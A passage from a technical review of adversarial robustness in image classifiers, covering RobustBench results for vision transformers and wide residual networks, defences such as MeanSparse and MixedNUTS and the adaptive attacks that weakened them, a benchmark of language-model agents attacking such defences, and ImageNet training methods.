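| ViT-B/2 | 85 million | 300 million | 3.5 × 10²⁰ | 94.92% | 72.52% |
| WRN-94-16 (Livermore) | 366 million | 500 million | 1.4 × 10²¹ | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| ViT-L/2 | 302 million | 500 million | 2.1 × 10²¹ | 95.76% | 74.97% |

With the same generated images and the same number of samples, ViT-B/2 beat the WRN-70-16 by 0.62 points and needed a little over half the computation. However, the WRN-70-16 is a weak baseline, because the Livermore study found it far too large for its training budget. The lead also depends partly on the settings. With β = 5 and label smoothing of 0.1, as in the 2023 method, ViT-B/2 scored 71.07%, only 0.38 points ahead, and its clean accuracy of 93.03% was slightly below the WRN-70-16's.

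The two Livermore networks are harder to beat. ViT-L/2 leads the WRN-94-16 by 1.26 points (126 test images), more than sampling error would easily explain, but its training took about 1.5 times as much computation. By the Livermore scaling law, training the WRN-94-16 on 1.5 times as many samples would add about half a point, so the lead at equal computation would be about 0.8 points. A similar calculation reduces ViT-B/2's lead over the WRN-82-8 from 0.93 points to about 0.2.

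The transformers did this with slightly worse generated training images, which had an FID of 1.82, compared with 1.65 for the Livermore images. That difference amounts to about 0.3 points under the scaling law. The transformers also had only 50 million generated images instead of 300 million, so ViT-L/2 trained on each one about eight times in the longest run. Wu and colleagues expect the Livermore images would improve their results further, but they couldn't test this because the images weren't public at the time.

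On this evidence, transformers are probably better than wide residual networks for the same computation, by perhaps half a point to a point. They don't clearly improve faster with longer training. Five times as many samples raised the robust accuracy of ViT-L/2 by 2.8 points, where the Livermore law predicts about 2.5 for a wide residual network. Three times as many samples raised that of ViT-B/2 by 1.2 points, less than the 1.8 predicted. As in the Livermore results, a smaller network trained for longer can be the better choice. ViT-B/2 after 6,000 epochs beat ViT-L/2 after 2,000 with less computation.

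Wu and colleagues found similar leads in two other tests. Against ℓ2 attacks on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.5, ViT-B/2 scored 85.40% after 2,000 epochs, compared with 84.86% for the WRN-70-16. On CIFAR-100 at 8/255, ViT-B/2 led the WRN-70-16 by only seven images, 42.74% to 42.67%, but its clean accuracy was 2.7 points higher. ViT-L/2 reached 44.07% on CIFAR-100 after 6,000 epochs.

They also compare heat maps of the areas each network relies on. The transformer's maps cover whole objects, while the wide residual network's concentrate on the centre. From this they conclude that the transformer has grasped what the images mean, but heat maps of a few selected pictures are weak support for such a broad claim.

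### The missing independent test

No independent test of the 74.97% result is known. Neither the paper nor its page on the publisher's website links to trained weights, which RobustBench normally requires, and no public copy has been found. RobustBench's April 2026 leaderboard doesn't include the network. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, July 2026) counted 98 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks on the leaderboard, all published between 2018 and 2024.

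There is no particular reason to distrust the result. ViT-L/2 is a plain adversarially trained network with no random or added components that could mask gradients, and stronger attacks have usually lowered AutoAttack's figures for such networks by about a tenth of a point or less. An independent test would mainly guard against errors in the evaluation. Wu and colleagues trained the network in one software framework, JAX, and converted it to another, PyTorch, for testing. Another team would have to repeat the training to measure how much the score varies between runs, which would be expensive because, at the reported speed, the longest run took about 43 hours on a TPU v4-256, a large cluster of Google's AI processors.

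If the ViT-L/2 result holds up, its clean accuracy may matter as much in practice as its robust accuracy. Bunzel compared the leaderboard's 98 networks with the best ordinary classifier, which labels 99.50% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. The ten most robust networks trailed it by an average of 5.85 points in clean accuracy. The smallest gap was 4.27 points, for a system that combines a robust network with an ordinary one. ViT-L/2 would trail by 3.74 points.

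### Other claims above 74 percent

Wu and colleagues' network is the only one known to have passed 74% through adversarial training alone. Two 2026 studies claim similar or higher scores for networks with added components, but such networks are much harder to test.

In *A combination of noise and bilateral filters achieve supralinear and scalable adversarial robustness in CNNs*, Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026) add random noise to each image and then apply a bilateral filter many times before a wide residual network classifies it. The filter averages each pixel with neighbours of similar colour, which smooths out small changes but keeps edges sharp. They trained a WRN-82-12 with this preprocessing and report a gain of 0.6 points over the previous best network. If that was the Livermore network, the new score is about 74.3%.

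Because the noise disturbs the gradient, Stalder and colleagues also used a stronger version of AutoAttack that averages the gradient over several random draws. On a small WRN-28-4, the preprocessing appeared to raise robust accuracy from 58.28% to 67.24%, but accuracy under the stronger attack was only 62.36%, so more than half of the gain disappeared. They rank their best network second by AutoAttack score but third overall, so its accuracy under the stronger attack was presumably below the 73.10% of the leaderboard's second-placed network.

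The highest claimed robust accuracy is 76.4%, from Wang's 2026 study, which used a shortened AutoAttack. Wang kept the Livermore network's trained layers and replaced the final step, which turns the network's internal features into a class. The new step measures the features' distance to a prototype, or typical example, of each class and chooses the nearest, whereas the original multiplies the features by a set of weights for each class. Wang argues that small changes to the features affect the distances less than they affect the products.

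Each prototype combines a long-term average from training with an average over the current batch of images, which the original classifier has sorted into classes. The prediction for one image can therefore depend on the other images in the batch. It can also jump when an attack moves an image from one class to another, and gradients don't capture these jumps.

Because a direct attack would be misleading, Wang attacked two substitutes, the original classifier and a smoothed version of the new one, and checked whether the resulting images also fooled the new classifier itself. Wang then ran Square Attack directly on the new classifier. On 2,500 images tested this way, robust accuracy rose from 74.1% to 76.4%, while clean accuracy fell from 93.7% to 91.9%.

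The gain of 2.3 points is too large to come from the small sample alone. But an attack on a substitute can miss changes that would fool the real network, and no independent test of the real network is known. MeanSparse, an earlier addition to the same Livermore network, also seemed to make it more robust until an attack designed for MeanSparse removed the gain.

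## Trained models altered afterwards: MeanSparse, MixedNUTS and others

Training the Livermore network that leads RobustBench took about 1.4 × 10²¹ operations, so improving a finished network without retraining it is attractive. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) inserts a small operator into the trained network. The operator seemed to make the Livermore network more robust, but an attack that worked around it more than removed the gain. Other additions to finished networks have lost even more under stronger attacks. Systems that combine a robust network with an ordinary one have held up better, but they are designed to raise clean accuracy and give up some robustness to do so.

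### How MeanSparse works

In a convolutional network, a channel holds the output of one filter at every position in the image. MeanSparse runs training images through the finished network and records the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of each channel. It then adds an operator next to the activation functions that changes each value a as follows:

output = μ if |a − μ| ≤ c · σ, and a otherwise

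The constant c sets how close to the mean a value must be for the operator to replace it. If a channel has a mean of 2 and the cut-off distance c · σ is 0.5, the values 1.8 and 2.3 both become 2, while 2.9 stays the same.

The operator assumes that values near the mean carry little information about the image, but that an attacker can hide small changes in many of them. If an attack moves a value from 2.1 to 2.4, the operator outputs the mean, 2, in both cases, so the change disappears. *MeanSparse* argues that removing this variation makes attacks much weaker and hardly affects the network's usefulness.

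The first half of that claim is well supported. On the Livermore network, the operator lowered clean accuracy only from 93.68% to 93.60%, a difference of eight images. A rough calculation shows why the drop is so small. If a channel's values follow a bell curve and c is 0.25, the operator replaces about 20% of them, but these values account for only 0.4% of the channel's variance.

The operator also blocks gradients. Its output is constant near the mean, so no gradient passes back through any value it has replaced. In the bell-curve example, each operator blocks about a fifth of the paths that reach it. If the blocking were independent across operators, a path through ten of them would stay open only about 11% of the time. The network's skip connections provide shorter paths, so the gradient doesn't vanish altogether, but it lacks much of the information an attacker needs.

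The gradient is correctly zero at 2.3, because a tiny change there has no effect on the output. But an attacker can make larger changes, and moving the value from 2.3 to 2.6 takes it out of the flat zone, so the output jumps from 2 to 2.6. Gradient-based attacks rarely find such a change because the zero gradient doesn't indicate which direction to move.

The jump could help an attacker. Raising a value from 2.49 to 2.51 raises the operator's output from 2 to 2.51, a change about 25 times as large as the change in the input. The operator removes some small changes but magnifies others, so its net effect on robustness depends on whether an attacker can find the ones it magnifies.

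### Attacking through the blocked gradient

Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) is a standard way to attack a network that contains a step with a useless gradient. The attacker runs the image forward through the real network and measures the loss. To compute the gradient, the attacker works backwards through the network but replaces that step with a smooth function that behaves roughly like it.

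For MeanSparse, an obvious stand-in is the identity function, which returns its input unchanged and has a slope of one everywhere. Suppose the loss would rise if a value of 2.3 were larger. The true gradient for this value is zero, so it does not lead the attack to raise the value. With the identity as a stand-in, the attack pushes the value upwards, and after a few steps it may pass 2.5 and change the real output.

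The stand-in only guides the search. The attack still has to fool the real network with an image inside the perturbation budget, so a poor stand-in can weaken the attack but can't make the defence look less robust than it is.

RobustBench lists results for both versions of APGD, AutoAttack's step-adjusting form of PGD, run with BPDA. This attack lowered the altered Livermore network's robust accuracy from 75.28% to 73.10%, 0.61 points below the unaltered network. The same operator had raised the AutoAttack score of Peng and colleagues' redesigned WRN-70-16 from 71.07% to 72.08%. With BPDA, that score fell to 68.94%, 2.13 points below the unaltered network.

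The operator apparently makes both networks slightly less robust. The result is clearer for Peng and colleagues' network, where the difference is 213 test images. The 61-image difference on the Livermore network is less certain, although the versions with and without the operator are nearly identical and should succeed and fail on mostly the same images, which makes chance a less likely explanation. Neither network was trained with the operator in place, which may partly explain the drop in robustness.

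An earlier version of *MeanSparse* included its own adaptive attack, but tested it only on a ResNet-18 and did not use BPDA. The abstract of the October 2025 version gives the record "in terms of AutoAttack accuracy". That is accurate, but a reader who takes AutoAttack accuracy as a measure of robustness would still conclude that the operator makes models more robust.

### Similar failures in other defences

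An earlier addition to a trained network, described in *Stable Neural ODE with Lyapunov-Stable Equilibrium Points for Defending Against Adversarial Attacks* (2021), had lost more than twice as much. It is a block that treats the network's features as a point moving over time according to a learned differential equation. The equation has stable resting points, so features that start slightly out of place should drift back to the same point.

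The simplest equation of this kind is dz/dt = −z, which has a resting point at zero. A disturbance shrinks by a factor of e per unit of time, so less than 1% of it remains after five units. The defence is designed to shrink disturbances this way, but the gradient with respect to the starting point shrinks by the same factor. An attack that relies on this gradient may then be using little more than numerical error from the equation solver.

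The defence adds a block to the WRN-70-16 that Rebuffi and colleagues trained on extra photographs. The original network has a robust accuracy of 66.56%, and the altered one scored 71.28% under AutoAttack. RobustBench also includes a transfer attack, which runs APGD on the original network and tries the resulting images on the altered one. This lowered the score to 64.20%, more than two points below the original network's.

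The transfer attack needs no gradient from the added block. If the attacked image moves the original network's features close to the resting point for a different class, the block will move them to that point. The block's stability helps only when the features start near the resting point for the correct class, and the original network determines where they start.

The k-winners-take-all network also has an unhelpful gradient, here because of its activation function. Each layer keeps only its k largest outputs and sets the others to zero. If k is 1, the outputs (5, 4.9, 1) become (5, 0, 0). Raising the second value by 0.2 changes the result to (0, 5.1, 0), which the gradient before the change does not indicate. Repeated runs of Square Attack found many such changes and more than halved the network's AutoAttack score. RobustBench also cites an adaptive test of a different k-winners-take-all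 network, an adversarially trained ResNet-18, whose robust accuracy was only 0.16%.

The table compares these networks. The last column shows how far AutoAttack's figure is above the best known one, in percentage points.

| Network | Without the addition | AutoAttack | Best known | AutoAttack's excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Livermore network with MeanSparse | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% | 2.18 |
| Peng and colleagues' network with MeanSparse | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% | 3.14 |
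| WRN-70-16 with neural ODE block | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% | 7.08 |
| k-winners-take-all | n/a | 18.50% | 7.40% | 11.10 |

Stronger attacks have lowered the leaderboard's figures for plain adversarially trained networks by at most 0.13 points. But AutoAttack can be wrong by several points when a defence adds something that disturbs the gradient.

RobustBench's flag for potentially unreliable results catches only some of these cases. It marks the neural-ODE and k-winners-take-all networks, but neither MeanSparse network. The flag relies on Square Attack, which on a typical robust network is much weaker than the gradient-based attacks. A defence can therefore make the gradient-based attacks fail on an extra two or three percent of images without Square Attack succeeding on those images.

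MeanSparse meets RobustBench's entry rules because enough of the gradient gets through its operator. Diffusion-based purification does not meet those rules. It adds random noise to an image, then uses a diffusion model to try to remove both the noise and the attacker's change. The randomness and the many denoising steps make the gradient hard to compute, so AutoAttack scores for purification are even less dependable than those for MeanSparse.

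### Combining a robust network with an ordinary one

The best ordinary networks label nearly every clean CIFAR-10 image correctly and fail under attack, while the best robust networks still mislabel more than 6% of clean images. Combining the two might give better clean accuracy without losing much robustness. A simple way to do this is to take a weighted average of their class probabilities:

p(mixed) = w · p(robust) + (1 − w) · p(ordinary)

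Suppose the weight w is 0.6 and the image is a clean photograph of a cat. The robust network gives "cat" a probability of 0.40 and "dog" 0.45. The ordinary network gives "cat" 0.99 and "dog" 0.01. The mixture gives "cat" about 0.64 and "dog" 0.27, which corrects the robust network's mistake.

An attacker might change the image so that the ordinary network gives "dog" a probability of 1. If the robust network still gives "cat" 0.85 and "dog" 0.10, the mixture gives "cat" 0.51 and "dog" 0.46, which is still correct. But if the robust network gives "cat" 0.60 and "dog" 0.30, the mixture gives "cat" 0.36 and "dog" 0.58, which is wrong because the robust network's margin for "cat" was too small to offset the ordinary network's error.

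What matters is the robust network's confidence margin, the difference between its probability for the correct class and its probability for any other class. The ordinary network's margin in favour of a wrong class can never exceed 1. The mixture is therefore certain to keep the correct answer if

robust margin > (1 − w) / w

which is 0.67 for a weight of 0.6. At a weight of 0.5 the required margin would be 1, which a network never quite reaches, so the robust network needs more than half the weight for this guarantee to be of any use.

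The ordinary network can correct the robust network's mistake on a clean image only if the robust network's margin in favour of the wrong answer is below the same number, (1 − w) / w. A lower weight on the robust network lets the ordinary one correct more mistakes, but also lets an attacker overturn more correct answers. The ideal robust network would have large margins when it is right under attack and small ones when it is wrong on clean images.

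*MixedNUTS* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) is designed to bring an existing robust network closer to this ideal. Before mixing, it transforms the network's logits with a nonlinear function that makes large margins larger relative to small ones. Because the function has only a few adjustable parameters, a search can set them and neither network needs more training.

In a two-class example, a gap of 1 between the logits gives a probability margin of 0.46, and a gap of 3 gives a margin of 0.91. Suppose the function replaces each gap with half its cube. The gap of 1 becomes 0.5, with a margin of 0.24, and the gap of 3 becomes 13.5, with a margin of almost exactly 1. If w is 0.7, the cut-off is 0.43, so the ordinary network can now correct an uncertain mistake whose margin has dropped from 0.46 to 0.24. It can't overturn the confident answer before or after the change. The robust network's own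 answers don't change, because the function keeps the classes in the same order.

This helps only if the robust network tends to be more confident when it is right than when it is wrong, even under attack. If it were equally confident in both cases, increasing the margins would strengthen its wrong predictions too.

The version of MixedNUTS on RobustBench combines an ordinary ResNet-152 with a robust WRN-70-16 trained on 50 million generated images. Its clean accuracy is 95.19%, and its robust accuracy is 70.08% under the standard AutoAttack. Bai and colleagues' adaptive version of AutoAttack lowered the robust accuracy to 69.71%, which the leaderboard uses as the best known figure. Compared with the leaderboard's two plain WRN-70-16 networks trained on 50 million generated images, MixedNUTS has about 1.9 points more clean accuracy and 1.0 to 1.4 points less robust accuracy.

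The mixture's design makes it less robust than the robust network alone. To fool the robust network, an attacker has to push another class above the correct one. The mixture can fail if the attacker only reduces the robust network's margin below the cut-off and misleads the ordinary network, which is easy to mislead.

*Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing* (2024) uses a third network to choose the weight for each image. Ideally it gives the ordinary network more weight on clean images and the robust network more weight on attacked ones. But an attacker can also target the third network and try to make it treat an attacked image as clean. The system has a clean accuracy of 95.23% and a robust accuracy of 68.06%. MixedNUTS doesn't use a third network. Its clean accuracy is almost the same, and its robust accuracy is 1.65 points higher.

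MixedNUTS lost only 37 images under its adaptive attack, far fewer than the defences in the table above. This is encouraging, but the same team designed both the defence and the attack. In 2020, researchers broke thirteen published defences whose authors had already tried their own adaptive attacks. An adaptive test by another team would therefore be stronger evidence than a second one by the same team.

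Mixing may also be unnecessary if single networks keep improving. Wu and colleagues report that their ViT-L/2 has higher clean and robust accuracy than both mixed systems.

### The cost in clean accuracy

Bunzel measured how much clean accuracy mixing could recover. He compared 186 networks from four RobustBench leaderboards with ordinary classifiers listed on the website Papers with Code. The table gives the average clean accuracy of the ten most robust networks on each leaderboard. The two right-hand columns give the accuracy of the best and the median ordinary classifiers trained without extra data.

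| Benchmark | Ten most robust | Best ordinary | Median ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 93.65% | 99.50% | 98.70% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 93.80% | 99.50% | 98.70% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 74.87% | 96.08% | 90.00% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 77.94% | 91.00% | 82.50% |

On the usual CIFAR-10 benchmark, the best ordinary classifier correctly labels 99.50% of the 10,000 clean test images. The ten most robust networks average 93.65%, which means they make almost 13 times as many mistakes. These ten include both mixed systems, and the other eight average 93.26%. Mixing therefore recovers about two of the six points that separate a typical top robust network from the best ordinary one.

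The ImageNet gap is 13.1 points against the best ordinary classifier but only 4.6 against the median one. The median isn't a very demanding standard, because the ImageNet list includes classifiers with accuracies as low as 38.1%, some of which had only a few examples per class to learn from. On CIFAR-100 the gap is large against either one.

Bunzel ranks networks by the AutoAttack column, which puts a MeanSparse network first on all four leaderboards. On CIFAR-10, ranking by the best known figure instead puts the unaltered Livermore network first. It also replaces the neural-ODE network in the top ten with a WRN-28-10, but this barely affects the loss in clean accuracy, since the top ten's average changes only from 93.65% to 93.52%.

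Part of the accuracy gap between ordinary and robust classifiers comes from comparing different architectures. The best ordinary classifiers may be larger or more modern, and they would probably be more accurate even if nobody used adversarial training. Bunzel therefore also compared each robust network with an ordinary one of the same or a similar architecture, which reduced the average gap on the usual CIFAR-10 benchmark from 12.0 to 7.6 points.

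This comparison has a serious weakness, because 94 of the 184 matches are proxies. When no published figure existed for an ordinary version of an architecture, Bunzel used the figure for a related architecture. For example, he compares the WRN-70-16 with a WRN-40-8, which has an accuracy of 95.34%. That is lower than the 96.0% he gives for the WRN-28-10, although the WRN-70-16 has about seven times as many weights. An ordinary WRN-70-16 would probably do better than its proxy, so the comparison likely understates how much accuracy these networks lose through adversarial training.

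The proxies are even less suitable for mixed systems. Adaptive smoothing trails its proxy by only 0.11 points in clean accuracy, but this understates the loss because the system contains an ordinary ResNet-152, which a fair comparison would include. Adaptive smoothing trails the best ordinary classifier by 4.27 points. Bunzel attributes the smallest gap to that classifier to MixedNUTS, but RobustBench's figures put the MixedNUTS gap at 4.31 points. When he used only exact architecture matches, the average CIFAR-10 gap was 7.9 points, close to the figure with proxies, though this covers just 41 networks.

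Whether the cost is worth paying depends on how often attacks occur. If an attacker alters a share s of the images, a network's overall accuracy is roughly

(1 − s) · clean accuracy + s · robust accuracy

If the best ordinary classifier gets every attacked image wrong, by this formula it is still the most accurate overall when attacks affect less than about 6% of images. MixedNUTS is the most accurate between about 6% and 27%, and the plain Livermore network is the most accurate above that. The calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious. If a mistake caused by an attacker does more harm than an accidental one, robustness is worth having at a much lower rate of attack.

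### Automating the attacks

The corrections to MeanSparse and the neural-ODE network required someone to work out how each defence disturbed the gradient and build an attack that accounted for this. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language-model agents could do this work. Each agent received a defence's code and a description of the defence, usually the original paper. It had to write a program that produced images that fooled the defended classifier.

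To find defences, Carlini and colleagues narrowed more than 600,000 scientific papers down to 211 that described sufficiently different defences and had public code. Most of the code would not run even after a few hours of work, often because it depended on outdated software. This left 51 working implementations from 46 papers. They included only one or a few versions of adversarial training, because variants that differ only in how they train a network make no difference to someone attacking it.

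They also used 24 defences that Google had rewritten in simple code for a self-study course. The agent that did best on the original research code broke about 11 of the 51 original defences (21%) and 54% of the course versions. Another agent, based on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, broke 75% of the course versions but only 13% of the originals.

The difference suggests that much of the difficulty was in understanding and running messy research code. The agents did not do significantly better when Carlini and colleagues gave them a paper explaining how to break the defence, so a lack of ideas was not the main obstacle. But the originals and the course versions are different sets of defences, and some of the originals may be harder to break.

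The other 79% of the defences are not necessarily robust. Researchers have shown more than thirty peer-reviewed defences to be ineffective, and Carlini and colleagues note that attacks without gradients are often enough to break a defence. An agent's success also doesn't prove that a method is worthless, since some of the implementations were simplified or may have had poor settings. The language models date from early 2025 or before, so newer agents would probably succeed more often.

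Automated attacks would still need careful checking, because errors in an adaptive attack can also make it look more successful than it is. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* describes an attack whose code allowed changes of up to 160/255, 20 times the intended budget of 8/255 and enough to turn a pale pixel nearly black. The note reports that the defence kept some of its robustness once the attack stayed within the budget. If the attacker publishes the altered images, anyone can easily detect such an error by measuring how far they are from the originals.

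## ImageNet models trained on labelled photographs

ImageNet is a collection of photographs of objects and animals. The usual version, ImageNet-1K, has 1,000 classes and about 1.2 million labelled training pictures. On the RobustBench leaderboard for ImageNet, an ordinary ResNet-50 labels 76.52% of clean images correctly and none under attack. The best robust accuracy rose from 38.14% in 2020 to 59.56% in 2023, and the current top entry is only 0.12 points higher. Most teams changed the network and the training method together, so telling which one produced the gain takes some care.

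### Why ImageNet and CIFAR-10 scores are not comparable

ImageNet networks usually take pictures of 224 × 224 pixels, so the attacker has 150,528 values to change, 49 times as many as on CIFAR-10. The standard budget is 4/255, half the CIFAR-10 budget. More than a hundred of the 1,000 classes are breeds of dog, so an attacker often only has to make the network misclassify one breed as another.

Robust accuracy depends heavily on the perturbation budget. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) tested a network with 75.9% clean accuracy. Its robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 66.9% at 2/255, 56.1% at 4/255 and 30.4% at 8/255. They had trained it at 4/255, but another 25 epochs at 8/255 raised the last figure only to 33.2%. That is less than half the robust accuracy of the best CIFAR-10 networks at the same budget. When they trained the network further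 on CIFAR-10, it reached 58.17%, far below the best networks on that dataset.

Clean accuracy also differs between ImageNet and CIFAR-10. In *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023) trained Swin-L, the transformer with 59.56% robust accuracy. Its clean accuracy is 78.92%, so it still correctly labels about 75% of those images under attack, compared with 79% for the leading CIFAR-10 network. Some of the clean errors are arguable, because many ImageNet photographs show more than one object. Its clean accuracy rises by about six points with revised labels that allow for this.

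Croce and colleagues test ImageNet networks on 5,000 of the 50,000 validation images. For a score of 59.56%, the standard error is 0.69 percentage points and the 95% interval is about 58.2% to 60.9%. They warn that scores can shift slightly with the software version. Melamed and colleagues, for example, measured Swin-L at 59.90%, which is 17 images more than 59.56%.

Liu and colleagues ran their own attacks on only 1,000 random validation images and reported 62.3% for Swin-L. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports that an independent check of four of their networks, including Swin-L, confirmed the published accuracies on the same 1,000 images, so an evaluation error is unlikely to explain the higher score. The images were probably easier, since all ten networks in both tests scored 1.0 to 3.6 points higher on them than on RobustBench's 5,000.

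### From 38 to 48 percent

The leading network of 2020 was a WRN-50-2, a ResNet-50 with wider layers and 69 million weights. Mo, Wu and colleagues (2022) narrowly overtook it with a Swin-B in *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers*. Swin transformers compute attention within small windows of the image and merge neighbouring patches between stages, so later layers work on a coarser grid. Mo and colleagues measured a robust accuracy of 38.61%. RobustBench lists 38.30%, meaning the Swin-B classified eight more images correctly under attack than the WRN-50-2. The Swin-B's clean accuracy was about six points higher than the WRN-50-2's.

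They had developed their training method on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. There they found that transformers need ordinary pretraining and gradient clipping, which limits the size of the gradient in each weight update. Without clipping, two of their three transformers did no better than chance. They also concluded that SGD works better than AdamW, the usual optimiser for transformers. RandAugment, which randomly distorts the training images, made results worse in their tests, and training for 80 epochs instead of 40 did not help.

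The last three conclusions did not hold on ImageNet. Liu and colleagues trained a Swin-B for 300 epochs with AdamW and RandAugment, and it scores 56.16% on RobustBench, almost 18 points more than another team's Swin-B. A third team's Swin-B, which Singh and colleagues tested on the same 5,000 images, scored 48.10%. Comparing a Swin-B from one paper with a ResNet from another is therefore very weak evidence about the two architectures.

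Mo and colleagues also compared the architectures on Imagenette at a budget of 8/255, where a Swin-S scored 73.8% and a larger WRN-50-2 scored 62.0%. This lead is weak evidence for transformers because the Swin-S began with weights pretrained on all of ImageNet-1K, including Imagenette's ten classes. The WRN-50-2 followed the default method for convolutional networks, which normally starts from random weights.

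The first large gain came from three XCiT transformers, whose attention relates channels instead of patches. Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal trained them with their light recipe. The networks, with 26, 46 and 104 million weights, reached 41.78%, 45.24% and 47.60% robust accuracy on ImageNet. Training lasted 110 epochs and used a single-step attack, so the gain did not come from stronger attacks during training.

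The table gives RobustBench's figures for the main networks up to 2023. The redesigned WRN-101-2 is from Peng and colleagues, and "stem" means the convolutional stem of Singh and colleagues.

| Network | Year | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 2020 | 64.02% | 34.96% |
| WRN-50-2 | 2020 | 68.46% | 38.14% |
| Swin-B (Mo and colleagues) | 2022 | 74.66% | 38.30% |
| XCiT-L12 | 2022 | 73.76% | 47.60% |
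| WRN-101-2, redesigned | 2023 | 73.44% | 48.94% |
| ConvNeXt-L with stem | 2023 | 77.00% | 57.70% |
| ConvNeXt-L (Liu and colleagues) | 2023 | 78.02% | 58.48% |
| Swin-L (Liu and colleagues) | 2023 | 78.92% | 59.56% |

### A convolutional stem and a better start

Singh and colleagues worked with two very different designs, a standard ViT and ConvNeXt. The ViT divides the image into patches once and keeps the same grid throughout. ConvNeXt, a modernised ResNet, uses convolutions instead of attention and shrinks the grid in stages. Both begin with a patch layer that turns each patch, 16 pixels wide in the ViT and four in ConvNeXt, into a vector in a single step. Neighbouring pixels on either side of a patch border therefore don't affect each other's vectors in this layer.

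The convolutional stem replaces the single step with several smaller ones. In the ViT it has four convolutional layers. Each moves its filters two pixels at a time, which halves the width and height, so the image shrinks from 224 pixels on a side to 112, 56, 28 and then 14. This gives the same 14 × 14 grid as 16-pixel patches, but the filters overlap, so information crosses the borders between patches from the start. The small ConvNeXt has only two such layers. The stem adds little to the size of a network. The small ViT, for example, grows from 22.1 to 22.8 million weights.

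They then changed the training in three steps. First, they started from the weights of an undefended classifier instead of random ones. Such a classifier has no useful robustness, but its low loss on clean images makes early adversarial training easier. It had been trained on the same ImageNet-1K photographs, so this step added no data. Because no public weights existed for networks with the new stem, Singh and colleagues took the public weights for all the other layers and ran 100 epochs of ordinary training before adversarial training.

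Next they added heavy augmentation (RandAugment, mixup, CutMix and random erasing). Finally they extended adversarial training from 50 to 300 epochs. The table shows robust accuracy after each step for the small versions of both designs, which have 22 to 29 million weights.

| Training | ConvNeXt-T | ConvNeXt-T with stem | ViT-S | ViT-S with stem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random start, light augmentation | 37.1% | 37.6% | 31.8% | 34.4% |
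| + ordinary pretraining | 41.6% | 42.2% | 39.1% | 44.3% |
| + heavy augmentation | 46.5% | 47.5% | 39.2% | 44.0% |
| + 300 epochs | 48.6% | 49.5% | 44.0% | 48.1% |

The three training steps together added 11 to 14 points to every network, while the stem added only about one point to the fully trained ConvNeXt and four to the ViT.

Heavy augmentation helped ConvNeXt immediately but had not helped the ViT after 50 epochs. Singh and colleagues think the ViT needs longer training to benefit from it. The ablation can't confirm this because it doesn't include a 300-epoch run with light augmentation, so the ViT's gain of four or five points in the last step might have come from the extra training alone.

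These results seem to contradict Debenedetti and colleagues, who found that heavy augmentation hurts. The initial weights probably explain the difference. When Singh and colleagues trained a ConvNeXt with heavy augmentation from random weights, training failed.

The strength of the training attack mattered much less. Training used two steps of APGD, the attack from AutoAttack that adjusts its own step size. After 50 epochs, the ConvNeXt-T with stem scored 46.4% with one step and 47.5% with two. A third step raised its final score from 49.46% to 50.16%, but raised the score of a ConvNeXt three times the size by only 0.14 points, or seven images.

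Enlarging the test pictures also raised accuracy by about a point, without further training. At 256 × 256 pixels, the ConvNeXt-B with stem, trained only at 224 × 224, rose from 75.9% to 76.9% clean accuracy and from 56.1% to 57.3% robust accuracy. This is surprising, because the larger picture gives the attacker 31% more values to change. The benefit disappears at larger picture sizes and attack budgets. At 8/255, the network is less robust on pictures 288 pixels wide than on the original size.

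### Attacks not seen in training

The stem helps most against attacks that were not used in training. Singh and colleagues tested every network with ℓ2 attacks at a budget of 2 and ℓ1 attacks at a budget of 75, with pixel values on a 0-to-1 scale. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the sizes of all the changes, so a budget of 75 lets the attacker turn 25 black pixels white. The ℓ2 budget lets the attacker change 400 values by 0.1 each, for example. Both budgets allow large changes to a small part of the picture, which the usual ℓ∞ budget forbids.

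With the full training method, the stem raised the ConvNeXt-T's ℓ2 robust accuracy from 38.0% to 48.4% and its ℓ1 robust accuracy from 14.9% to 24.5%. It raised the ViT-S's ℓ2 robust accuracy from 37.5% to 50.4% and its ℓ1 robust accuracy from 15.1% to 26.7%. Singh and colleagues say they don't know why such a small change helps so much.

A higher ℓ∞ score does not guarantee better protection against other attacks. Heavy augmentation raised the ℓ∞ score of the ConvNeXt-T without the stem by almost five points but lowered its ℓ2 score by more than four. The ranking of architectures also depends on the attack. With the stem and 250 epochs of training, ConvNeXt-B leads ViT-B 56.14% to 54.66% against ℓ∞ attacks, but ViT-B leads 56.30% to 49.12% against ℓ2 attacks and 32.06% to 23.34% against ℓ1 attacks. RobustBench's ImageNet ranking for attacked images uses only the ℓ∞ score, so it does not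 reflect robustness to ℓ2 or ℓ1 attacks.

### A benchmark of 55 networks

Liu and colleagues compared 55 ImageNet classifiers under the same tests in their benchmark, ARES-Bench. The networks range from older convolutional designs such as VGG and ResNet to ConvNeXt and several families of transformer. Some were trained normally, some were pretrained on larger datasets or without labels, and others were adversarially trained. The researchers tested each network against three white-box attacks, including AutoAttack, and five transfer attacks, and on ten sets of unattacked pictures.

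Liu and colleagues report a curve for each network instead of a single score. They search for the smallest budget at which the attack succeeds on each image, then plot the share of images still classified correctly at each budget. Earlier studies had disagreed on whether transformers are more robust than convolutional networks, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the studies' different budgets. In one of their own comparisons, changing the attack budget reverses the ranking. At 4/255, a ResNet-152 trained at 16/255 scores 41.0% and one trained at 4/255 scores 46.7%, but at 8/255 the first network is more robust.

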